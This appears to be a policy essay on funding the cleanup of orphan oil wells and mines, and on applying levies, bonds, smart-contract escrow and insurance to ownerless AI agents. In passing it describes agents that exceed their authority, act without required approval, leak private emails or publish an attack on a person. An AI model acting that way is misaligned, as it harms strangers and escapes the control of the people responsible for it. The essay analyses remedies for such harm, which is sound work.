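In November 2021, the United States set aside $4.677 billion to plug orphan wells and restore the land around them, including $4.275 billion for wells on state and private land. By the end of September 2025, the government had distributed about $1.85 billion, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Orphaned Wells Program Annual Report to Congress* (2025). The recipients had not spent all of it. Federal agencies, for example, had money for 1,115 wells and had plugged 231. States had plugged 10,257 wells by June 2025, and tribes had plugged 30 by September.

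Raimi and Cilento studied about 2,150 of the sites in six states and found an average cost of $67,000. Five sites cost $1,000 each, and nine cost more than $1 million each. Costs are also rising. In Texas, the state's cost to plug a well rose from $23,807 in 2016 to $55,629 in 2026, according to IEEFA, a think tank that studies energy finance. News From The States reported that New Mexico spent $28.4 million to plug 114 wells in its latest fiscal year, which is about $249,000 per well.

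The program will not clear the backlog. States had 92,203 orphan wells on record in 2020 and 141,959 in 2023, an increase that the Interior Department attributes largely to better records. Closing every well on the 2023 list at $67,000 each would cost about $9.5 billion, twice the program's budget. States estimate that another 250,000 to 740,000 orphan wells are missing from their records.

Some wells are probably also not worth plugging at these prices. Work at the sites in Raimi and Cilento's study cost about $145 million and produced estimated benefits of $30 million to $40 million, mostly in higher property values nearby. Where contractors had measured methane, the cost of plugging exceeded the climate benefit in 75% to 80% of cases. Resources for the Future's *Federal Orphaned Oil and Gas Well Program Provided Benefits at a High Cost* (2026) cautions that the true benefits are probably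 larger, since the study leaves out some gains to ecosystems and captures only part of the reduced risk to health. Plugging the worst leaks first would still do more good per dollar.

Public money also depends on politics. The Trump administration initially froze the state grants and then released them slowly, S&P Global reported in June 2026. In May, the Interior Department had issued guidance for the next round (*Interior Unlocks Funds for Orphaned Well Clean Up*, 2026). It still hadn't offered the money most likely to prevent new orphan wells, the $700 million reserved for states that improve their plugging standards and strengthen their programs.

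### The surviving industry: Alberta's levy

In Alberta, the Redwater ruling requires a failed oil and gas company's remaining assets to go toward clean-up before they go to creditors. The Orphan Well Association, a nonprofit founded in 2002, closes wells that no one else will close. The surviving companies pay for most of its work through a yearly levy.

The Alberta Energy Regulator's *Orphan Energy Sites* explains how this works. Each year, the regulator recommends a total based on the number of orphan sites, the number that may follow, and how fast the association can close them. The provincial government decides the final amount, and the regulator divides it among companies in proportion to the estimated cost of closing their own sites:

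$$\text{levy}_i = T \times \frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j}$$

Here $T$ is the total levy and $L_i$ is company $i$'s estimated closure cost. The total for 2026/27 is C$154.56 million, so a company with 2% of the industry's estimated closure costs pays about C$3.1 million. Companies that miss the 30-day deadline may owe a 20% penalty.

The levy went up by 7%, too little to keep up with the cost of company failures. In April 2026, the association took on 2,980 wells from a single bankrupt company, Long Run Exploration. *The Orphan Well Association Annual Report 2025/2026* (Yewchuk, 2026) reports that the association's inventory rose from 4,200 wells in March to 7,302 in July, and that the estimated cost of closing its sites rose from C$1.16 billion to C$1.66 billion.

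The association also owes C$330 million to the federal and provincial governments. The annual provincial loan is interest-free, according to The Narwhal, so taxpayers already subsidize a system that was meant to spare them the cost. Even if no other company failed, repaying the loans and closing every site would take almost 13 years of the levy at its current rate. Yewchuk lists three insolvent companies that could soon add another C$368 million.

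Regulators and the association expect the levy to rise 7% a year, which would take it above C$300 million and clear the present inventory around 2037. Yewchuk doubts that Alberta's aging producers will be able or willing to pay twice as much in ten years. He calculates that companies have underpaid by about C$1.7 billion since 2014. Collecting that in one year would require a levy 11 times the present one, which would probably bankrupt some companies and create more orphan wells.

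Besides the orphan wells, Alberta has many more that still have an owner. The Pembina Institute's *All Alberta taxpayers bear the cost of oil and gas sector's unpaid bills* (2026) puts the cost of closing all of the province's conventional wells at C$36.6 billion. The yearly levy is about 0.4% of that. The levy is sustainable if most companies close their own wells. If a long slump in oil prices bankrupted many of them at once, it would fall far short, because fewer companies would be left to pay a larger bill.

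### Western Australia's mining fund

Until 2013, Western Australia tried to collect clean-up money in advance by taking a bond for each mining site. The bonds totaled A$1.2 billion in 2011 but covered less than a quarter of the expected clean-up cost, and the state could spend each bond only on the site it was taken for, according to the Office of the Auditor General Western Australia's *Government agencies made significant improvements since 2011*.

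The Mining Rehabilitation Fund replaced most of these bonds with a yearly payment. Mining companies report how much land they have disturbed and in what way, and a table of standard rates converts this into an estimated clean-up cost. According to a fact sheet from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, companies pay 1% of the estimate every year. They pay nothing for sites with an estimate of A$50,000 or less.

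By June 2025, the fund held A$356.3 million, up from A$36 million ten years earlier, according to the Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration's *Mining Rehabilitation Fund Yearly Report 2024–25* (2025). It spent A$25.8 million that year. Companies' contributions can pay only for mines that were abandoned after the fund began or that were abandoned by companies eligible to contribute. Only the interest can pay for older sites. This keeps today's companies from paying directly for 150 years of mining, but it makes work on old sites depend on interest rates. When rates were low between 2020 and 2022, the department postponed several projects.

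The fund is far smaller than the bonds it replaced, but the state can use it wherever a company fails. Replacing the bonds also freed a good deal of capital. In 2014, the bond system still tied up A$978 million, according to Mining Weekly's *WA may withhold enviro bonds from high-risk operators*.

The levy gives a mining company less reason than a bond would to clean up early. Suppose a company pays A$100,000 a year for a mine with an estimated clean-up cost of A$10 million. If it spends A$5 million restoring half the land, its payment falls by A$50,000 a year. That is a 1% return, less than it could earn by leaving the money in a bank. With a full cash bond, the company would get A$5 million back for the same work. Even the old bonds, which covered a quarter of the clean-up cost, would have returned up to A$1.25 million if they were in cash.

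An official review recommended rewards and penalties if the department found that mines needed stronger incentives. In its *DMPE response paper Mining Rehabilitation Fund 10-year review* (2025), the department replied that it also uses inspections and can still demand a bond. It acknowledged that inflation had weakened the fund because the standard rates had not kept up with costs. Mines under special agreements with the state, including some of the largest, mostly don't contribute, although the government has renegotiated a few agreements to bring those mines in.

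### Why careful firms pay for careless ones

Suppose an industry has ten firms, each with $1 million of clean-up to do and no bond. The five careful firms each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the five careless ones each have a 9% chance. The expected clean-up bill left by failed firms is $500,000 a year.

| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to the fund | $10,000 | $90,000 |
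| Flat levy | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Risk-rated levy | $10,000 | $90,000 |

Under the flat levy, each careful firm pays $40,000 more than it costs the fund, and each careless firm pays $40,000 less. A worse problem is that the flat levy discourages care. Suppose a careless firm could become careful by spending $50,000 a year, which would save the fund $80,000. All ten firms would share that saving, so the firm would get back only $8,000 and stays careless. A careful firm could save $50,000 by becoming careless and would pay only $8,000 more in levy. With a risk-rated levy, a firm keeps the whole $80,000 that its care saves the fund, so both kinds of firm save money by being careful.

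In general, a precaution that lowers the chance of failure by $\Delta p$ saves the fund $\Delta p \times c$, where $c$ is the clean-up cost. With a flat levy and $n$ firms, the firm that pays for the precaution gets back only

$$\frac{\Delta p \times c}{n}$$

so the incentive nearly disappears in a large industry. The Alberta and Western Australian levies are flat in this sense. They charge more for larger clean-up duties, but two Alberta companies with the same estimated costs pay the same even if one is close to bankruptcy.

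Risk-rating is difficult because a regulator has to measure the risk, and because the firms with the highest charges are often the least able to pay them. A $90,000 levy could bankrupt a careless firm that would have survived a $50,000 one. Western Australia takes a cruder approach and still requires bonds from high-risk operators, such as those that breach environmental rules or are already under administration. However, it is probably too late to ask a company for more money once it is under administration.

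### Does a rescue fund encourage abandonment?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the cost. Trout calls this charity hazard when the expected rescuer is the government. If drillers know a fund will plug their wells, they have less reason to save for the work.

A cleanup fund may have little effect on the owners of a failing company, who lose the company whether or not anybody plugs its wells and receive nothing from the fund. It probably affects regulators more, because it lets them avoid an unpopular demand for bonds. Yewchuk describes Alberta's levy as part of a bargain in which the industry accepted responsibility for orphan wells and the province was lenient about sales of wells between companies. The regulator collected little security, and inactive sites built up to about 89,000 by 2020.

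The US evidence is less clear. *Who Pays to Plug Inactive Oil and Gas Wells*, published in Resources, found that average clean-up costs exceeded average bonds in 10 of the 12 states it compared. But bonds were low long before the 2021 federal program began, so federal money can't have caused the problem, though it may make states less eager to raise bonds.

The best reply to the moral hazard argument is that many sites have no owner left to influence. Companies drilled hundreds of thousands of US wells before any law required plugging, and requiring bonds now can't make those companies pay. Unless someone else pays to plug these wells, the neighbors are left with the damage. A government can limit the moral hazard by covering old sites unconditionally and requiring bonds or risk-based payments for new ones. Western Australia separates the money for old and new sites, but it hasn't based contributions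 for new sites on risk.

### A levy for AI agents

The shopkeeper who lost $40,000 is in the same position as the Alberta farmer if no operator, developer or host is liable. A pooled fund could pay to shut down orphaned agents and to compensate the people they harm.

Shutting agents down should be fairly cheap. The marketing company in the earlier example could close its agents properly for $100 each. At that price, $1 million would close 10,000 agents, but it would compensate only 25 shopkeepers. Hard-to-trace agents would cost more to close, but a fund should probably still start with closure. Compensation, for which EU member states may already set up schemes, should have a separate account so that one large claim can't use up the money for stopping other agents. As with methane leaks, the fund should first pursue the agents that can do the most harm, such as those that can still spend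 money or access private data.

Operators are the obvious payers, since their neglect creates orphaned agents. But there are many of them, and some are anonymous. Hosts and the developers that sell access to models are fewer and already send bills. They could collect the levy from operators as part of the price, on any of several measures:

| Measure | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Companies already keep accounts | Charges a safe, popular service heavily and a free open-weight model nothing |
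| Computing used | Hosts already measure it | A small agent with access to a bank account may be more dangerous than a large, harmless computing job |
| Number of agents | Closest to what could be orphaned | Nobody can count them reliably, and an operator can combine several into one |

The most practical levy seems to be a percentage of what customers pay for hosting and model access. A 0.1% levy on $1 billion of these payments would raise $1 million. Because the rate would be flat, careful operators would pay for careless ones, much as Woodside's competitors do under Australia's offshore levy. Hosts could reduce this unfairness by charging less for accounts that shut down automatically unless a named person renews them. A host can check that setting more easily than it can judge an operator's finances.

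People who run agents on their own computers with open-weight models would escape the levy, and other customers would pay for shutting down their agents. But an AI fund could start before there was a large backlog of orphaned agents. Western Australia's fund built most of its balance in years when it spent little, while Alberta is still collecting for companies that have already failed. An early levy would be a guess, though, because nobody knows how many agents are orphaned each year.

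### Making AI companies cover each other's catastrophes

A small levy could not pay for a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a company developing the most capable AI models caused more harm than it could pay for, the other such companies would have to pay the rest. The proposal is based on the state guaranty associations in US insurance, through which surviving insurers cover claims against one that fails.

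If the laboratory in the earlier example, which has $10 billion, caused a $50 billion disaster, the other laboratories would owe the remaining $40 billion under Friedman's scheme, divided in proportion to their risk scores. A laboratory with a quarter of their combined score would owe $10 billion.

That gives the rival a reason to prevent the disaster. If its chance is 1%, the rival's expected loss is $100 million, so a safety tool that halved the chance would be worth $50 million to the rival, even if only the other laboratory used it. Friedman expects companies to share such tools, agree on outside audits and perhaps set up a joint insurer, as large US law firms have done. Competition law could block agreements among rivals, so he suggests an explicit exemption.

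To prevent moral hazard, Friedman proposes that the responsible company should normally spend everything it has before the others pay, so that it gains nothing from their money. This prevents moral hazard, but the scheme itself gives the company no new reason to be careful, because it loses $10 billion either way. Any improvement has to come from pressure by its competitors, who may know little about its unreleased models and may each hope that another will pay for the audit.

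He also considers letting the others pay earlier, for example when bankruptcy would interrupt important safety work or send the company's staff to a less careful competitor. The responsible company could repay them over time. Paying earlier would weaken the deterrent, because a company with a 50% chance of rescue from bankruptcy would have less to fear than one with no chance.

Friedman's method for dividing the bill is also weak. He suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, and compares it to how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges US banks. But these factors mostly measure a company's size, so a large, careful laboratory could owe more than a small, reckless one. The flat levy has the same problem. A better formula would charge companies less if they took precautions that an outsider can verify.

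Trout thinks that market-based schemes such as Friedman's try to "reinvent the wheel" and prefers compulsory catastrophe insurance, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. One advantage of a mutual is that it collects premiums before anything goes wrong, whereas Friedman's scheme would bill companies afterwards, when a disaster might have cut the value of every AI company. The two approaches could be combined, since Friedman would have insurance pay first and charge the other companies only for the remainder.

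The scheme also relies on courts to hold somebody liable. Friedman acknowledges that if they rarely do, the other companies have little to fear. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make it easier to hold companies liable by imposing strict liability for catastrophes. Even with both laws, the victims of an orphaned agent would get money from the other companies only if the agent had caused a catastrophe and a court had held a member of the scheme liable. They would have no claim on the pool if the agent ran on a model from a company outside the scheme, perhaps in another country.

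## What would a bond or insurance for AI agents cover, and how large would it be?

A bond or insurance policy, unlike a levy on surviving firms, takes money from a firm while it is still in business, so somebody has to set the amount in advance. For a well, the main item is the cost of closing it, which engineers can estimate. AI agents may cost very little to stop, but the harm they do to other people before then could range from none to enormous.

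### Ten thousand agents

Suppose a company running 10,000 agents fails. If a register shows where each agent runs and who can switch it off, a contractor might stop them for $50 each, or $500,000 in total. If the contractor first has to trace them by following payments and writing to hosts one by one, the job might cost $2,000 each, or $20 million. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the agents do $50 million of harm to strangers before they stop, or $500,000 in expected harm. With these invented figures, a $500,000 bond would pay for the shutdown only if the register existed, and would leave nothing to compensate anyone the agents harmed.

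| Bill | Amount | Share that a $500,000 bond pays |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping registered agents | $500,000 | All |
| Stopping agents that somebody has to trace | $20 million | 2.5% |
| Harm to strangers, if it happens | $50 million | 1% |

The $500,000 bond equals the expected harm, but it is too small to cover the harm if it happens. There is a 1% chance of $50 million in harm, and in that case the bond would leave the victims $49.5 million short and pay nothing toward stopping the agents. A regulator could miss this shortfall by comparing the bond only with the expected harm.

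Bonds large enough to cover the harm would be wasteful. A hundred such companies would need $5 billion of bonds in total, although on average they would cause only one $50 million loss. Insurance could cover the same losses for a premium of about $500,000 per company plus the insurer's own costs, if the losses don't all happen at once. Bonds are better suited to covering closure, because somebody eventually has to stop every company's agents and the cost is fairly predictable.

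Boomhower's estimate of the damage from an orphan well is less than twice the typical cleanup cost, while the possible harm in the example is 100 times the closure cost.

A closure bond can still prevent harm if somebody can spend it quickly. A well may leak for years, so taking months to claim the bond adds relatively little harm. But an agent that costs strangers $100,000 a day does $500,000 of damage in five days, which is as much as it would cost to stop all 10,000 agents.

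### What would the bond cost each year?

There seems to be no published rate for a surety bond on AI agents. The nearest prices are Trout's figures for insurance. Cyber policies typically cost 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit a year. Technology errors-and-omissions policies, which cover a technology company's professional mistakes, cost 0.3% to 3%. At the errors-and-omissions rates, a $500,000 bond would cost $1,500 to $15,000 a year, or at most $1.50 per agent. A $20 million bond for untraced agents would cost $60,000 to $600,000 a year.

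These rates are probably too low for a start-up. If a start-up has a 10% chance of failing within the year and leaving its agents running, the insurer would pay out $50,000 on average and lose money on a $15,000 premium. The insurer would therefore charge start-ups more than stable companies or demand collateral, as insurers do with financially weak oil companies.

The amount should also rise with the number of agents, to avoid the flaw in blanket bonds for wells. At $50 per agent, a $500,000 bond would cover 10,000 agents, and the operator would have to add money before starting another. A regulator could set the rate at $50 for a registered agent and $2,000 for an unregistered one. This would give operators a good reason to register their agents, though the higher rate would apply only to unregistered agents that someone had found.

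### Bonded Recourse

An operator could also lock the bond in a smart contract that pays claims without the operator's consent. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, designed and tested a system of this kind, called Recourse. It works in five steps:

1. The operator registers a contract for one type of action, such as changing a particular database table. The contract sets out how to repair a mistake, which losses count, what evidence a claim needs, the deadlines, and a formula for the payout.
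2. The operator, or an insurer on its behalf, locks the bond in the smart contract. It is in USDC, a digital token meant to hold its value at one US dollar.
3. The agent acts, and a program signs a record of the data before and after.
4. If something goes wrong, a recovery program first tries to undo the damage, for example by restoring a backup. It signs a second record of what it couldn't restore.
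5. The victim claims the remaining loss. Anyone can dispute the claim during a set period by putting up money of their own. If nobody does, the smart contract pays. Disputed claims and those with weak evidence go to arbitrators.

Before each action, the system checks that

$$B \geq E_{\text{open}} + P_{\max}$$

where $B$ is the bond, $E_{\text{open}}$ the most that earlier actions could still cost it, and $P_{\max}$ the largest payout for the new action. The sample contract for a database table has a maximum payout of $1,000 and a bond of $10,000, so ten actions can be open at once, but not an eleventh.

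Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse on a simulated database, introducing faults and measuring harm in artificial units. They compared Recourse with a system that checks permissions and tries to undo mistakes but has no bond.

| | Without a bond | With Recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | 6,796 | 5,464 |
| Harm repaired | 1,796 | 1,796 |
| Harm paid for from the bond | 0 | 1,198 |
| Harm left with the victim | 5,000 | 2,470 |

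Across ten sets of random faults, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8% on average, with a margin of error of 12.6 percentage points. In the run shown here, bond payouts accounted for a little under half of the improvement. The rest came from actions that the two systems treated differently before those actions ran, so less harm occurred.

An ordinary escrow company that applied the same payout rule did exactly as well in the simulation. The blockchain's advantage is that the operator can't keep the money by refusing to pay or, presumably, by disappearing, which would matter a great deal with an orphaned agent. But the operator also runs the programs that repair the damage and sign the records. If the operator is gone, a victim may have a bond to claim against but lack the evidence that triggers automatic payment. The claim would then go to arbitration or follow the contract's default.

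Bindschaedler and colleagues also ran the system with real database, code and cloud software on a single machine. All the evidence in that test came from the operator's own programs, and such evidence is too weak for automatic payment under Recourse's rules. They leave getting signed evidence from the companies that host the data to future work.

In the tests, when failures were independent, a bond equal to the maximum payout for one action worked as well as a larger one, but a bond half that size left more harm uncompensated. When failures came in bursts, a bond of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous failures but not 16. The size needed therefore depends mostly on how many agents could fail together, and a thousand agents running on the same model could all make the same mistake on the same day.

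Small claims may not be worth settling on a blockchain. At the network prices the team assumes for ordinary use, one undisputed claim would cost about $278 in fees, or 28% of the $1,000 maximum payout. The fee doesn't grow with the claim, so it is a smaller share of larger ones. The system also relies on outsiders to spot inflated claims. In a simulation where nobody did, losses were about five times as high.

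The main limit of Recourse is that it excludes leaked data, irreversible payments, damage to reputation, and uncapped knock-on losses. It could pay for a deleted database that the operator can mostly restore. It couldn't pay for the private emails that the agent Ash gave to a stranger, or for the post attacking Scott Shambaugh. Recourse is closer to a guarantee for an operator's customers than to protection for strangers. The shopkeeper wouldn't qualify, because no contract named her website as something the price-checking agent might damage.

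### Stakes posted by the agents themselves

An agent with its own wallet could post a bond without an operator. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes three ways to make somebody pay for harm an agent causes: the person or company behind the agent is liable, the agent carries insurance, or the agent locks up a stake in cryptocurrency that it loses if it does damage. An agent with a poor record would have to lock up a larger stake. Xu recommends starting with the liability of the people or companies behind agents and gradually moving toward insurance and stakes.

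Xu doesn't deal with the possibility that the stake loses its value. Suppose an agent locks up $10,000 worth of its own token, like those that the Spore.fun agents issued, and the price falls by 80%. The victims can then collect only $2,000. To guarantee a payment of $H$ after the price has fallen by a fraction $d$, the agent needs a stake of

$$S = \frac{H}{1-d}$$

which here is $50,000. The fall is also likely to come at the worst time, because buyers will sell an agent's token when they hear that the agent has done something harmful. A coal company's assets have the same weakness as collateral for its clean-up bond.

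If an orphaned agent's stake loses value, there is no operator to add to it, and the agent may have no other money. Stopping the agent from acting as soon as its stake fell below the required amount would therefore work better than asking for more collateral, as a lender normally would. Recourse similarly blocks an action that the bond can't cover. This rule would limit new harm, but it wouldn't restore the money available to compensate people the agent had already harmed.

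Stable collateral avoids most of this. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI developers. Buyers of these bonds lose money if a defined disaster happens. A separate legal entity would hold the buyers' money, typically in safe assets that are easy to sell, and the developer would pay the buyers a regular return, like an insurance premium. USDC is also a better choice than an agent's own token, though its holders depend on the company that issues it.

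Xu also suggests that agents without money could stake their reputation, a score based on their past work. This might deter an agent that expects to keep trading under the same name, but it wouldn't compensate a victim. In Xu's design, an agent can create a new identity and start work at once. An agent with a bad reputation would then lose only the business that its old name would have brought in.

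### What did insurers cover in 2026?

In 2026, many insurers got permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, while a few sold special policies for it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. It also cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

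Many of these insurers use optional wording from Verisk, a company that writes standard insurance forms. Its main exclusion took effect in January 2026. According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from a trade association of insurance agents, the exclusion applies to any system that has learned from data and can create content or responses. An agent built on a language model clearly fits this definition. The exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which normally includes libel. If a company's agent published an attack like the one on Shambaugh, a policy with this exclusion probably wouldn't pay for the lawsuit.

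It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Carrier Management (2026) that insurers were moving very quickly to limit their exposure. But in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a Verisk executive who helped write the wording said he didn't know how many insurers had adopted it. CSIS notes that AIG filed an exclusion but had no plans to use it. Counts of filings therefore overstate how much cover companies have already lost.

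Most policies still don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputed claims. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks cyber or property insurance may cover business interruption involving AI, such as the failure of a logistics platform. In a July report, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies whose premiums didn't account for it. AIUC sells AI insurance and benefits if companies worry about their existing cover, though researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the report. The same month, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

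Companies can buy explicit AI cover in modest amounts. The specialist insurer Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. Some products exclude the companies that need them most. AXA XL's AI cover, for example, is for companies that develop or run their own generative models, not for users of someone else's service.

The closest product to insurance for a runaway agent is a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that the insurer Cowbell will sell from January 1, 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it applies in cases such as when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or gets stuck in a loop. The policy may cover the cost of isolating the agent, the usage charges it ran up, and compensation to other people for injury or property damage. The isolation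 costs and usage charges are similar to closure costs. The shopkeeper might still get nothing, because she lost sales but had no property damage.

Timing is a more serious gap for orphaned agents. Suppose an operator closes in March, its insurance ends, and its forgotten agent takes down the shop in June. Trout explains that one common type of liability policy covers only incidents that happen while it is in force, and the other covers only claims made during that time or a short extension. Neither would pay the shopkeeper. To cover such a case, an operator would have to pay in advance for insurance that lasts until somebody confirms that its agents have stopped. None of the 2026 products described here is advertised as offering this.

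### Would insurance make agents safer?

Trout and two of his critics disagree about whether insurers can reduce harm as well as pay for it. In December 2025, Trout, who works for AIUC, argued for a compulsory insurance scheme that would apply only to the few developers of the most capable models and cover only specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover.

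He reasons that insurers study a risk closely only when they could lose a lot on it. If the law instead required many developers and operators to carry about $100 million each in coverage for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete for business, exclude catastrophes, and learn what to charge from claims as they came in. Under his scheme, a single specialist insurer could lose so much that it would have to inspect the laboratories. American Nuclear Insurers, his model for this, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants, and adjusts each plant's premium based on the results.

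Trout would also stop developers from insuring themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive would probably approve whatever its owner wanted to do.

This cover would be expensive. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of it for 6% to 10% of the limit a year. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. By comparison, OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million in 2025. Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover more than $500 million, so he wants the government to encourage developers to set up their own mutual insurer, and to threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't.

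In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurance to disappoint as cyber insurance did. In 2012, the US government hoped that cyber insurers would find out which security measures worked and reward companies that used them. Most insurers instead based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so improving security barely changed what a company paid.

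They give several reasons for this failure. Most companies didn't have to report attacks, so insurers lacked data. Attackers also changed their methods, and a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. Insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires to judge a customer's security. Even their claims records often didn't show which protections a company had, because the lawyers overseeing an investigation sometimes didn't want that written down.

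Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, name agents that place unwanted orders or send money to the wrong place among the risks that insurers will struggle to model. Li, an actuary, makes a similar point in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. An agent may leave only a thin record of what it did, and it may behave differently when given the same task again. Past losses are also a poor guide to future ones. The AI-related losses listed by CSIS range from 812 Canadian dollars, over an airline chatbot's false answer, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

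Trout replies that insurers can require precautions even when they can't price them. Many cyber insurers, for example, won't cover a company unless its staff need a second proof of identity to log in. He adds that even a crude premium based on a company's size makes the company pay more as it grows, which could discourage it from expanding a dangerous business.

That is a fair reply, but it works less well for forgotten agents. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a company may require a second proof of identity and still forget to turn it on for some old accounts. Similarly, a company could honestly tell its insurer that all its agents have expiry dates because it has forgotten the ones that don't. An insurer would have to check the host's records instead of asking the customer.

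The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Trout himself expects little from a broad insurance requirement with low limits, such as one covering every operator. His scheme would help after a catastrophe but not after the loss of $40,000 in sales. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI, he also leaves open whether outside checks of AI systems will become "box-ticking exercises". Insurance therefore looks more useful for compensating victims of ordinary orphaned agents than for preventing the harm.

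Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report AI incidents and test their systems. The reports would also help insurers by showing how often agents cause harm and what it costs. CSIS draws the same lesson from cyber insurance and proposes a national incident database and licensed outside inspectors. Both proposals are compatible with compulsory insurance and would make it work better.

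Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. If courts would reject the shopkeeper's claim because she lost only money, an insurer has no reason to charge the operator for that risk or to help prevent it. A government that wanted to protect her would have to make operators liable for her loss or require a policy that pays victims directly.

Even with good data, an insurer could face many losses at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm in a year. If the accidents are independent, it can expect about ten of them and $500 million in claims. If all the operators use the same model and would all be affected by a single fault, the insurer instead faces a 1% chance of $50 billion in claims. The average annual loss is the same, but no ordinary insurer could survive a $50 billion loss. This is why CSIS wants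 Congress to prepare a government backstop for the largest losses, like those for nuclear accidents and terrorism.

### Should the operator, the developer or the host pay?

| | What it can do | Why it might be the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Knows what the agents are for, limits their number and shuts them down cheaply | May be poor, anonymous or abroad |
| Developer | Makes the model safer and usually has more money | Can't count or stop agents that run on downloaded models |
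| Host | Stops the agent and already bills the operator | Doesn't know what the agent does, and can't reach agents on home computers |

The operator should post the closure bond, because it decides how many agents to start and whether to stop them. But an operator that plans to disappear won't post a bond voluntarily, and no regulator can visit every rented server. The host is better placed to enforce the duty. It could take a $50 deposit for each agent and return it when the operator shuts the agent down. Since agents are hard to count, the host might instead take the deposit for each account or server.

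A deposit would also give a bankruptcy trustee a reason to look for agents that own nothing. If the trustee could stop all 10,000 agents for $10 each and recover a $50 deposit on each, the creditors would gain $400,000.

The host could require operators to prove they have insurance for harm to strangers, and suspend their agents if the policy lapses. An operator that stops paying premiums may well have stopped watching its agents too, so a lapse would be a warning. The host shouldn't have to provide this insurance itself, since it can't see what its customers' agents are doing and would have to charge careful and careless customers about the same.

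Developers are the natural choice to cover catastrophes, as Trout proposes, since a fault in a model can affect thousands of operators and few operators could pay for even one disaster. At present, developers' contracts shift risk to their customers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to the amount it paid in the previous 12 months. A start-up that spent $3,000 on the model that year and had to pay the shopkeeper $40,000 could recover at most $3,000, even if a fault in the model caused the loss. The limit hurts small customers most because they have less money to absorb such a loss.

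### Small firms and open-source projects

A small firm could afford a closure bond if the amount depended on its number of agents. At $50 per agent, a start-up with ten agents would post $500. If the law instead set a minimum of $500,000 for every operator, the start-up might pay a 3% premium of $15,000 a year, or $1,500 per agent, and many small firms would give up or move to a host abroad. The Texas bonding rule drove out many small drillers, but those drillers had caused a good deal of pollution. There is no evidence yet that small AI operators do more harm per agent than large ones.

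Insurance is harder to scale down. In the example, expected harm is $50 per agent, so ten agents should cost about $500 a year to insure. An insurer would spend much of that on paperwork and have no money left to check whether the start-up was careful. A sensible law would exempt agents that can't spend money, contact strangers or reach private data. The operators of more dangerous agents could buy cover as a group, through their host, to share the overhead.

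If developers had to post the bond, open-source projects would have the most trouble. Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw as free software and later handed it to a foundation, according to Li. Anyone can download it and connect it to another company's model. If the foundation had to post $50 for each of the more than 41,000 exposed installations that SecurityScorecard counted, it would need over $2 million, and it has no customers to collect that from. The foundation also cannot shut down a copy on somebody else's computer.

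A duty to post money should therefore fall on whoever runs the software, not whoever publishes it. A company that sells hosted OpenClaw agents can pass the cost on to its customers. The project itself could help at almost no cost, for example by making each new agent stop after 90 days unless its owner renews it. An owner could remove that limit from the open-source code, but someone who has forgotten about an agent is unlikely to have done so.

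## Who can find an ownerless agent, and who may shut it down or take it over?

A bond or a levy can pay for stopping an orphaned agent only if somebody can find the agent and has the right to act. Orphan wells show how much can go wrong at the first step. In 2020, Oklahoma estimated that it had 105,907 undocumented orphan wells, meaning wells it had some evidence of but hadn't verified. The estimate fell to 61,049 in 2023 and to fewer than 26,000 by May 2026, partly because state officials matched old records to wells and identified operators who were still responsible for them (Wrotenbery and An, 2026, *2026 IOGCC Orphan Well Update*). At the federal program's average cost of $67,000 a site, every 1,000 wells matched to a solvent operator would save the public about $67 million.

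A 2025 academic article put Oklahoma's number at 309,462, twelve times the state's latest figure. Wrotenbery and An, who work for the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission (IOGCC), through which oil-producing states cooperate, object that the article assumed drillers didn't have to register oil wells until 1947. Oklahoma had required a record of every completed well since 1917.

The national figures are no more reliable. The US Geological Survey's *Analysis of the United States Documented Unplugged Orphaned Oil and Gas Well* credits IOGCC with an estimate of 310,000 to 800,000 undocumented orphan wells. IOGCC replies that it never made a national estimate. It published the numbers that states sent in, and six states sent none.

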